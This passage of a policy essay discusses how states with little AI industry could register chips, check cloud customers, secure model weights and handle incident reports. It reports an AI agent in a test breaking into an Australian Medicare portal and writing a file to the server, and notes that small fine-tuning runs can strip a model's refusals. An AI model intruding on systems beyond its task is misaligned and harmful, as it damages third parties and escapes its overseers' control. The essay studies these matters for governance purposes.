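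The Speedmatrix case shows how little the government could do under existing law. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies breaking US export rules. *The New York Times* had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for the Chinese company Alibaba. Johari said he could not see which law would allow an investigation if Speedmatrix had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). A day later, his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, which would have required a permit.

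After the United States blacklisted Speedmatrix and six other companies, MIDA prepared to advise all data-centre operators not to host or serve them, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Operators can ignore advice, but under a licensing law the regulator could make excluding such tenants a condition of the licence and suspend any operator who kept them. The ministry did have some records, and used MIDA's files to state that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary was neither an operator nor a tenant in Malaysia.

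Later in November, Johari narrowed the plan, saying in a reply published in The Straits Times that operators would have to declare only processors subject to US export controls. That is enough for a government that mainly wants to show Washington where the restricted chips are, but it is a poor basis for controlling frontier AI. An operator could fill a hall with chips just below the US thresholds and declare none of them. Each time the United States relaxed its rules, more chips would drop out of Malaysia's register.

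Import figures also give the wrong total. A company that imported 5,000 chips in 2025 may have sold 1,000 of them since, and another that bought its chips from a Malaysian dealer may have imported none. A useful register would start with the chips at each site on a fixed date and add every later arrival and removal. It would also need to list every tenant with more than a set number of chips. The Malaysian draft covers hyperscale customers, according to The Business Times, but a tenant that rents space in order to re-export chips could well be a small trading company.

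The Digital Ministry expects to bring the Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill to parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. Until then, operators have no specific legal duty to provide much of the information officials need, and many have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told *The Star* that the first priority should be secure, confidential reporting. His concern is reasonable, since a list of chips, locations and tenants would be valuable to competitors and thieves.

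### Electricity as evidence

Accelerators use a lot of power, and utilities already meter large customers, so electricity use could serve as a check on the declared chip counts. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts and the newer B200 1,000 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Those figures are for the chip alone. Nvidia's own server with eight H100s can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. That makes 1.275 kilowatts per H100. At an efficient site, cooling and electrical losses add about 10%, which brings the total to 1.4 kilowatts per chip:

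1,000 kW ÷ (1.275 kW × 1.1) ≈ 710 H100s per megawatt

Other reasonable assumptions give quite different results. At an older site in a hot country, cooling and losses might add 50% to the servers' power use, and a megawatt would then run only about 520 H100s. If power for the rest of the server and for cooling rises in proportion to the chip's, a megawatt runs about 500 B200s, which amount to over 1,100 H100-equivalents because each B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100. The number of chips also depends on how heavily they are used. A site that draws half a megawatt on average may have 350 H100s running at full load, or many more that often sit idle.

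Ordinary servers also make AI chips harder to detect from a site's power use. Malaysia's 117 approved data centres will have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar*. That averages about 200 megawatts per site, and 1 per cent of that would run 1,400 H100s. A cluster of 16 draws about 22 kilowatts, less than one fast charger for electric cars, and nobody could detect it from the site's electricity bill.

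Officials would also have to rely on metered electricity consumption, because the amount of power an operator reserves is a poor guide to the chips on site. An operator may reserve 100 megawatts and use 50, and Johari wants to charge for the unused half to discourage early bookings. The utility's meter readings could become less informative if data-centre companies build their own power supply, which Malaysia's ministers are discussing. The regulator would then need meters on the company's site as well as the utility's records.

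Tom's Hardware objected to the Malaysian plan on these grounds, saying it was virtually impossible to work out the number of accelerators from power consumption alone. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) notes that Johari had not said whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites. Tom's Hardware did accept that power data could help expose discrepancies between imports and operations. If a tenant declares 5,000 H100s, for example, they would need about 7 megawatts at full load. If the tenant's meter shows 1 megawatt month after month, most of the chips are idle or gone. If it shows 12, the tenant is running more than it declared. Either reading would be a good reason to send an inspector, though neither would prove an offence.

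In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 technical methods of control. He rates power monitoring as usable today for coarse detection but finds that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. No published study gives the false-alarm rate for power monitoring. Software that also used network traffic and measurements from inside the servers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but the data-centre operator was cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their work. A regulator should therefore use power data to choose which sites to visit, and base penalties on what inspectors find there.

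### Licence thresholds in other states

Singapore passed a licensing law on 7 October 2026. Operators will need a licence for data centres with at least 3 megawatts of "critical IT load", the power that goes to the computing equipment, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*. A separate licence covers major colocation and cloud sites of at least 10 megawatts, along with large cloud providers. For most breaches, the regulator can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

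MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), the responsible ministry's statement, gives the bill's aims as security, resilience and environmental sustainability. The thresholds suit those aims, but they would be far too high for controlling AI training. Three megawatts of computing equipment is about 2,350 H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training at 10^24 FLOP, which a cluster that size would reach in about five days on the assumptions behind the draft's 16-chip limit. A threshold in megawatts also becomes laxer as chips do more computation per watt. A state that wanted to control AI would do better to set the limit in H100-equivalents and use electricity only as a rough filter.

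The Singaporean procedure is easier to copy. Companies have six months to apply, and those that apply in time may keep operating until the regulator decides, according to The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback, pledges to streamline implementation*. Existing sites get more time to meet the energy rules. About two-thirds of the country's roughly 70 data centres, fewer than fifty sites, will need a licence. The draft treaty allows 120 days to find and declare every cluster above 16 H100s, about two months less than Singapore gives well-known companies to apply.

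Poorer states have begun to write rules too, though the evidence is thinner. The Straits Times reports that Thailand stopped approving new data centres in 2026 while it develops national standards. A freeze is crude, but it gives a government with few specialists time to write conditions before more sites open. Nepal, which is closer to a low-compute state, drafted a bill that would require any company that wants to run a data centre to apply for a licence and undergo tests, according to New Business Age's *Govt Proposes Licensing for Data Centres*. Without a size threshold, such a rule would cover small server rooms with no AI chips, and a small ministry could spend most of its time on them.

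### Counting chips on site

Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin physical inspections immediately, since these require access to the building but no new technology. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart describe international inspectors, but a national regulator could do the same work as part of licensing.

The inspector would arrive with the operator's declaration, the customs records and, if the manufacturer cooperates, a list of the serial numbers it sold to that site. Counting the racks and servers takes little skill. The operator's staff can run a program that lists the accelerators in each server, but they could falsify its output, so the inspector has to open some servers at random and compare the chips with the list.

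Billing records can also be used to check how many chips a cloud provider declares. Ansari notes that providers already record the type of chip and the chip-hours that each customer uses. A provider that billed 3 million H100-hours in a 30-day month must have had at least 4,167 H100s, because each chip can supply only 720 hours, so a declaration of 3,000 would be false. This check works only for rented chips, and a company that uses its own machines has no such bills.

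The number of servers the inspector must open depends on the threshold. Suppose a site declares 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, but the operator has secretly sold some of the chips and left the empty cases in place. If 50 servers are empty (400 chips), an inspector who opens 72 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only two are empty (16 chips), the inspector would have to open about 970 for the same chance. A small team could therefore check a large site by sampling if the threshold were several hundred chips, but with a threshold of 16 it would have to open most of the servers, or rely on cameras and seals to show that nobody had touched them since the last visit.

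Cluster size matters even more in the search for undeclared sites. A cluster of 400 H100s draws more than half a megawatt and needs substantial cooling. The utility could list every connection of that size, and inspectors could rule out the known factories, hospitals and shopping centres. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers in an ordinary server room, so officials would have to rely on sales records and interviews, as expected in the draft treaty.

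The higher threshold makes inspection manageable but reduces control. On the same assumptions as before, 400 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, while 16 would take two years. A host state with hundreds of server rooms would need a large, permanent search to enforce the lower threshold. A low-compute state might have only a handful of owners to visit, so it could probably register known clusters even at 16 chips, but it would have much more trouble showing that there were no others.

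## Who would check the customers of cloud computing providers?

An inspector can locate every declared chip and still not know who is using it, because cloud customers work over the internet. Customs permits and data-centre licences do not identify these customers either. The minimum package therefore includes cloud customer checks. These resemble the checks a bank makes before it opens an account, which the FATF has already extended to dealers in bitcoin and other virtual assets.

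### The steps of a check

The provider first establishes who the customer is. An email address and a credit card are often enough to open a cloud account, but the provider would ask a large customer for a registration certificate, an address and the name of the person signing, and check them against the public company register.

The provider then has to trace the customer's ownership up to the ultimate parent, which nobody else controls. A second company may own the customer, and a third may own the second. Each company may be registered in a different country, with different disclosure rules.

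Measuring a customer's use is easier, because providers already record it for billing. If one parent company owns several customers, the provider has to add their accounts together. A size threshold keeps the work manageable by exempting small customers, such as a student who rents one chip for an afternoon, from ownership checks.

The provider keeps copies of the documents and usage records so that an investigator can reconstruct who had access. If a customer passes the threshold or will not answer, the provider reports the customer, applies for permission to serve it, or refuses service. The law firm Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), advises data centres to write audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts. Without these rights, a provider that discovers a hidden owner partway through a contract might be able to comply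 with the law only by breaching the contract.

### Earlier proposals

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a scheme of this kind in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to set a compute threshold high enough to cover only frontier development and to adjust it over time. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. One of their arguments was that a provider can suspend a customer's access at any moment, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip.

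In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule with similar elements. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and to report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The AI part of the proposal was based on an order President Biden signed in October 2023. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the proposal imposed no duties.

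Chinese companies could apparently rent chips they were not allowed to buy. A US rule of October 2023 required a licence for advanced chips bound for third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule.

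### The US rule of 19 November 2026

The United States now regulates chip rental through its controls on the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency takes comments until 19 January 2027. According to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

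A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the performance scores that customs officers would use for single chips. National Law Review puts an H100 at 15,832, which gives:

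12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre could therefore rent 757 H100s to such companies and would exceed the trigger with the 758th. The numbers are smaller for newer hardware, at 334 B200s or four GB300 racks of 72 chips each.

This is stricter than earlier US policy. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s need only about one megawatt under the earlier assumptions for an efficient site.

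The trigger has a weakness as a limit on training, however, because TPP measures speed, and the amount of training a customer can do also depends on how long it keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the trigger. At half their peak 8-bit speed, the assumption behind the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips, they would perform 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 22 times that draft's threshold for banning training. A company that rents 2,000 H100s for a single day exceeds the trigger, but at that speed its chips would perform less than a hundredth as many FLOP. A universal rule about training would work better if it counted chip-hours over several months.

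Splitting the chips between sites does not avoid the trigger if the sites work together. The rule counts "linked data centers" together when they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, even if their only link is digital. So 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia could count as 800. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether a data centre must combine separate restricted customers. Two unrelated Chinese companies using 500 H100s each would exceed the trigger if combined, at 15.8 million TPP, but not if counted separately, at 7.9 million each.

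The rule also covers a customer's own customers. It applies if a company from an unrestricted country rents the chips and then trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to a restricted company. The last category is very wide. An American AI company that runs its model in a Malaysian data centre and sells access to a bank in Zimbabwe is providing a model to a restricted company. One bank is very unlikely to use 758 H100s, but to know how much all such customers use in total, the data centre's operator would need figures that only the AI company has.

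### When a data centre will not answer

A supplier that needs a licence only if it "knows" about a restricted customer might prefer not to ask. US export law already treats a supplier as knowing something if the supplier is aware that it is highly probable. Under the new rule, the supplier must also obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use until the supplier has resolved the doubt.

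A state with few inspectors would benefit from copying this part of the rule, because it requires chip sellers to question the data centres and lets them withhold the next delivery. But a seller sees only what the data centre chooses to show it, so a well-written compliance manual may satisfy the seller even if nobody at the data centre follows it.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the ownership test in the note on customer checks as also covering control, so a Chinese investor with 30% of the shares but a majority of the votes could count. Other parts of US export law are narrower for now, because BIS has suspended a separate rule that would extend its controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues that suspension until 10 January 2027.

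### Chips already in place

A data centre that bought its chips lawfully may need a licence later if it starts serving restricted companies above the trigger. Suppliers that ship without a licence have to warn the recipient of this, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that served such customers before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The clause applies to "significant" computing power but doesn't define "significant".

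BIS also interprets its 2023 rule as having always covered rentals in which a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. This adds a second test, based on share instead of quantity. A Chinese company renting 700 H100s in a data centre of 10,000 passes both tests. One renting 120 in a data centre of 200 uses far less computing power but fails the share test, because it uses more than half of the total.

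Commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users, are exempt if the supplier files a report. A provider would find it hard to check that a customer with 2,000 chips uses them only to run such systems. Katten also point out that the preamble seems to contradict the exemption, since it requires data centres that serve these systems to have a licence after 90 days.

The rule leaves two other routes open. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a company in Virginia can rent 800 H100s to a Chinese customer without the licence that the rule requires of a Malaysian company. It also removes the specific control on exports of model weights that was part of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, so a customer with access to enough chips can train a model and download it without a licence under that control.

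### Licences for five countries, and the Emirates

Advanced chips now need a US licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to change hands there, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Officials decide each application on its merits, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS. This gives host states a direct reason to build the institutions that the minimum package would require.

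Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent need no licence under this part if the supplier reports to BIS every month. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the destination. The US government will receive a monthly account of chips in Malaysia that the Malaysian government may not have. The exemption also favours American cloud companies over local ones, which have to wait for a licence.

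The summary of the rule does not name the United Arab Emirates, but Holland & Knight report a licence requirement for it too, except for transactions involving only preapproved entities. This would fit the July 2026 change described in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), which gave licence-free access to AI chips to the Emirati government and approved companies, including the Emirati firms G42 and Core42 as well as Amazon, Apple and xAI. A government that the United States trusts can evidently get better terms than its neighbours, whether or not its supervisors are any better.

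Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require new licences for chips, lower their status in the export control system or blacklist the companies involved. Import restrictions could hurt even a low-compute state that buys no chips but sells coffee or clothing to the United States.

### Poor states on the restricted list

The list of restricted countries comes from US arms embargoes. Besides China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, Katten names the Central African Republic, Eritrea, Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan and Zimbabwe, among others. None of these six has an AI industry.

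Few companies in these countries could afford 758 H100s. The more likely harm is that providers refuse every customer from a country on the list, because that is cheaper than examining them. A university in Haiti that rents eight H100s uses about 1% of the trigger, but a cautious sales department may still turn it away.

If every state had to apply the American list, Zambia would have to screen customers from two neighbours, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Zimbabwe would have to enforce a rule that treats its own companies as a risk. Neither government would have much reason to enforce the rule well. China could also veto any Security Council resolution that named it.

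A universal duty would probably have to set the same threshold for customers from every country, perhaps with a UN list of barred companies. This would be fairer but more work. Under the US rule, a provider only has to establish that no restricted company is behind the customer or benefits from its work. If nationality did not matter, the provider would have to ask every large customer what it was training, and somebody would have to judge the answers.

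### Is renting out a chip an export?

The main legal objection to the US rule is that a data centre exports nothing when it rents out its chips, because the hardware stays where it is and the customer receives only the results. BIS used to agree, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's earlier advice that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services. Congress has not passed the bill, and critics can reasonably ask why the agency needed it if it already had the power.

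The US reply relies on an existing category in export law, "transfer (in-country)". If chips in a Malaysian data centre go from a permitted use to a prohibited one, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs its approval, even though nobody has moved or sold them. BIS also calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", because the restricted companies already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves.

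The reply makes sense as policy, since a company can train the same model on rented chips as on its own. The legal argument is weaker, because it depends on stretching the meaning of "transfer" and explaining away BIS's own advice. BIS's claim that the 2023 rule already covered renting is weaker still. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the agency's statements about past arrangements as contestable. Companies that relied on the earlier reading now have to decide whether to report themselves.

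Other states can avoid this dispute by writing laws that regulate cloud providers on their territory as a service industry, as they regulate banks, without calling the service an export. A state that only added chips to an older strategic trade law would face the same objection as the United States.

### A customer in three countries

Suppose Coral Render, an invented company registered in Fiji, rents 1,000 H100s from a cloud provider in Malaysia. The provider owns the servers and keeps them in a property company's colocation hall. A Fijian lawyer holds Coral Render's shares on behalf of a robotics company in China, which wants to train a model. At half speed, as before, the chips would take under twelve days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

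| Who | What they can see | What they probably cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord of the hall | The provider's name, its electricity use, who enters | Coral Render, or anything that runs on the servers |
| Cloud provider | Coral Render's papers and payments, the chips and hours it uses | The Chinese owner, and what the software does |
| Chip supplier | Its sale to the provider, and the provider's account of its checks | Customers who arrive later |
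| Fiji's company registrar | The lawyer's name as shareholder | That the company rents chips |
| Malaysian regulator | The site, its operator and about 1.4 megawatts of demand | Any customer that the provider does not report |
| Chinese authorities | The parent company, perhaps its foreign holdings | The rented chips, unless the parent reports them |

The 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the provider needs an American licence if it knows about the Chinese owner. It sees a customer that has a Fijian certificate, a Fijian shareholder and a bank account, and that pays on time. A careful provider would ask why a small firm in Fiji needs a cluster that costs millions of dollars a year, and where the money comes from. It could also notice that the engineers always log in from China, although they could hide this by routing their connection through another country.

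Fiji has no significant AI chips in this example, but the provider's check depends on Fijian law. If the law required Coral Render to declare the person or company for whom the lawyer holds the shares, and the provider could consult that record, it would learn who that is within a day. Without such a record, the provider has to rely on the lawyer's word.

The robotics company could also split its order between providers. If Coral Render rents 500 chips in Malaysia and a sister company in Samoa rents 500 from a different provider in Thailand, each provider counts 7.9 million TPP and neither order reaches the trigger. Only an authority that received both reports, with the same owner named in each, could add the two orders together. The reporting threshold would therefore have to be well below the threshold for refusing a customer, and supervisors in the two countries would have to share the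 reports they receive.

### Colocation

The landlord in the example knows the least about who uses the machines. It has no password for them, and its tenant may add or drop customers every hour without telling it. A law that made "the data centre" check its customers could therefore put the duty on a company that cannot carry it out. WilmerHale read the US rule as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, so it is arguable whether the rule covers a landlord that only houses the hardware.

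The problem is worse if there is no cloud provider. Coral Render could buy the 1,000 chips itself, install them in the rented hall and let its parent use them remotely. The landlord would see an ordinary tenant with its own machines, and no company in Malaysia would have a cloud customer to check. The US licence for chips entering Malaysia might catch the purchase, but not if Coral Render bought chips that a Malaysian dealer sold without a licence.

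The law could cover both situations by placing the customer check on whoever controls access to the machines, including an owner who lets a related company use them. The landlord would keep only its licensing duties, which are to name its large tenants and to cut one off if the regulator orders it. Even this would be new in Malaysia, where ministry officials had no data on operators' Chinese customers in November 2026.

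### The state's part

Providers can carry out the individual checks, but for those checks to be reliable, the state needs a law that sets the thresholds, specifies which companies must check, and overrides confidentiality clauses where a provider has to report. Without that override, a customer could sue the provider that reported it.

A supervisor then has to find out whether the checks happen. Its staff could pick twenty large customers from the billing records and ask the provider to show how it traced each owner. They could also apply for an account under the name of a shell company and see whether the provider questions the application. Both tests depend more on people who can read company accounts than on AI experts, so a bank supervisor could lend some of the staff.

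Penalties have to be large compared with the revenue at stake. Renting out 1,000 H100s at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour brings in $17.5 million a year. The maximum fine for a company under Malaysia's export law is about $4.8 million, which a provider might treat as a cost of keeping the customer. Suspending a provider's right to serve large customers would be a heavier penalty.

The company-ownership register is the one part that every state would need, even a state with no cloud providers. Officials would have to make companies name their real owners, and would themselves have to check at least some of the entries and answer questions from foreign providers and supervisors. In a low-compute state, the company registrar would therefore do most of the work of checking cloud customers. Even a host state with an excellent supervisor would depend on the registers of all the countries where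 its customers' owners set up companies.

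## What could such a state do about AI models and incidents?

The last two duties in the minimum package are to protect valuable model weights and stop prohibited work on request, and to report serious incidents. A state with no AI developer has no frontier models of its own, but it may have copies of other countries' models. Some are secret and stored in a foreign company's data centre, while others are public and anyone can download them.

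### Secret weights on foreign-owned servers

An American company with customers in Southeast Asia may keep its model's weights on servers in Malaysia so that answers reach those customers faster. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the operator capped the servers' outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, which is enough to send text to a few thousand users at once, copying the model over the network would take more than 11 days.

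Few small administrations could judge whether such defences work. An inspector can check doors, cameras and visitor logs, but testing the software takes specialists who are scarce even in rich countries. The state could more easily require operators to declare any frontier model weights they hold and to show a security certificate from an auditor whom the developer's home government accepts. One official could run that scheme. It would probably add little where the developer guards its own servers, since the developer has the most to lose from a theft, and more where the developer has left security to a local cloud provider.

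Penalties for theft need only a short law, and most governments have related laws to build on. The *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024*, from the UN's International Telecommunication Union, found that legal measures were on average countries' strongest area of cybersecurity. But an offence of unauthorised access may not cover an engineer who was allowed to open the weights file and then sold a copy. The law should therefore make it an offence to copy or pass on protected weights without the owner's permission, however the person obtained them.

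A licence for transfers abroad would be harder to enforce, because customs officers would not see a file sent over an encrypted connection. The state would also be enforcing a control that the United States has dropped from its own export rules. Prosecutions would be rare in either case. The main practical benefit is that suspects could not take refuge in the state because the act was legal there, and its police could answer foreign requests for evidence. A conviction may deter other thieves, but it cannot recall copies of stolen weights that have already been published.

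### Shutting down a deployment on request

A foreign government or developer might ask a state to stop a model running on its territory, for instance because someone is using it to attack computer networks. An official would first confirm that the request is genuine by calling back on a number already on file. Public internet registries show which company holds the model's network address. The official would then order that company to suspend the customer's account or, in a colocation hall, to cut power to the tenant's machines. In either case, the order would also require the company to keep a copy of the disks as evidence.

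A small administration could do all this if it had the legal power and someone on duty at night. It could seldom tell whether the request was justified. A competitor could invent an emergency, and a government could use the same power to close a service it dislikes. The law should allow the administration to act only on requests from a short list of bodies, and should let a court review each order within days.

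The order's effect depends on the size of the deployment. An operator who loses 10,000 H100s cannot quickly rent as many elsewhere, so the order would delay it by weeks or months. A customer using eight chips can move the model to another country the same day. If the weights are public, the order stops one user and leaves everyone else's copies running, though that may still be worth doing while an attack is under way.

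### Models that anyone can download

Restrictions on downloads would achieve the least of the four controls. A ministry can order internet providers to block the main websites that distribute open models, but users can reach those sites through a foreign connection, find a copy elsewhere or bring one in on a drive. The restrictions would mainly hurt the state's own universities and software firms. Thorough blocking would require internet censorship that few small administrations could run, and people abroad would still have access to the same models.

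The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves downloads alone and limits further training of powerful models to 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need about 73 days to reach that limit, so a regulator with a chip register could at least ask the few owners of such clusters what they are doing. Much smaller runs can change a model's behaviour, however. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. A model with 70 billion weights and a training set of 10 million tokens would therefore need:

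6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

The same 16 chips could in principle do that in under five minutes. Such a run may be enough to remove a model's trained refusals, and inspectors would not see it. The state could more usefully ban large cloud providers from offering a prohibited model as a service, since it already knows who those providers are.

### What the existing laws make reportable

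Incident-reporting laws, by contrast, are meant to help a government learn what has gone wrong. Those that cover frontier models are written for places where the developers operate or sell.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developer | EU AI Office | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet applicable) | Provider of the system | Authority of the member state where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
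| California's SB 53 | Developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | New office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |

In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common format for describing AI incidents. Reporting is voluntary and has no deadline. The G7's reporting framework is also voluntary, and covers how companies manage risks in general.

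If every state copied California's SB 53, Malawi would have an office to receive reports but no company required to send them. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model or a theft of its weights is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The EU's high-risk rules would cover more companies because they apply to products such as medical devices and recruitment software, but most of the resulting reports would have nothing to do with frontier AI. None of these laws requires the office that receives a report to warn an affected government outside its jurisdiction.

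### The Medicare portal

Australia experienced the effects of this in 2026. It has no frontier developer and no advanced chip production, so it counts here as a state with no AI industry, though it is rich and has a capable signals intelligence agency.

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. This agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public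 query page without requiring an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the intrusion's impact relatively minor and said the agent's contacts with three other government websites appeared normal. But no Australian agency had noticed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

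OpenAI did not know about the breach until it searched the records of billions of test and training runs for misbehaviour. It found the breach on 11 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Of the 84 days between the breach and the notice, nobody knew for the first 54 and only OpenAI knew for the last 30. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second period. New York's 72-hour deadline would have cut it by 27 days and California's 15-day deadline by 15, but the breach probably met neither law's definition of a reportable incident, since nobody was hurt. OpenAI said it spent the 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, because a false alarm wastes the recipient's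 time. A law could allow for it by requiring a short first notice within 72 hours and the details later.

The government then handled the notice slowly. OpenAI had sent it to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where the cybersecurity team found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. The team began validating the claim on Monday 14 September, and on Tuesday it confirmed the weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. It took nine days from the email for the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute to learn of it.

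Two years earlier, GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had found Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective". The agency agreed to ten recommendations from ANAO.

Australia plans to introduce an AI incident reporting bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that notifying was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Albanese announced on 10 November that reporting would be mandatory and that a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The published recommendation, however, is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia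 AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Another recommendation is legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses.

A poorer state could copy the text, but it could do little to enforce the penalties against a company with no office or assets there. Albanese could also complain to OpenAI's chief executive in person, which few leaders of small states could count on being able to do.

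### How a weaker state would have found out

A state without Australia's resources could have learned of the breach from its own monitoring, from OpenAI or from a third party such as a foreign cyber agency. Its own monitoring would probably have failed, since Australia's did. The agent's requests reached the server through a public page, and an official who saw them in the log would have struggled to tell them apart from the automated probing that public websites constantly receive.

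OpenAI's email might not have reached anyone, because a small statistics office may have no address for such messages. Website owners can publish one in a standard file called security.txt, but ITU cites a survey in which fewer than 0.7% of sites did so. Even if a staff member had read the email, they might have had no server logs to check it against. If the server kept its logs for 60 days, it would have deleted the entries for 18 June by mid-August.

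Ordinary breach-notification laws would not have helped much. ITU counted 177 countries that had, or were drafting, at least one regulation on data protection, privacy or breach notification, but notification duties usually depend on a leak of personal data, and OpenAI found no evidence of one. A weak state would most likely have learned of the incident from the press, after OpenAI or another government had published the story, or not at all.

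### National computer emergency teams

An AI warning would naturally go to the national computer emergency response team, a small group of specialists who take reports of cyberattacks, warn possible victims and help them recover. Governments also expect these teams to do preventive and educational work, according to *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), a report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

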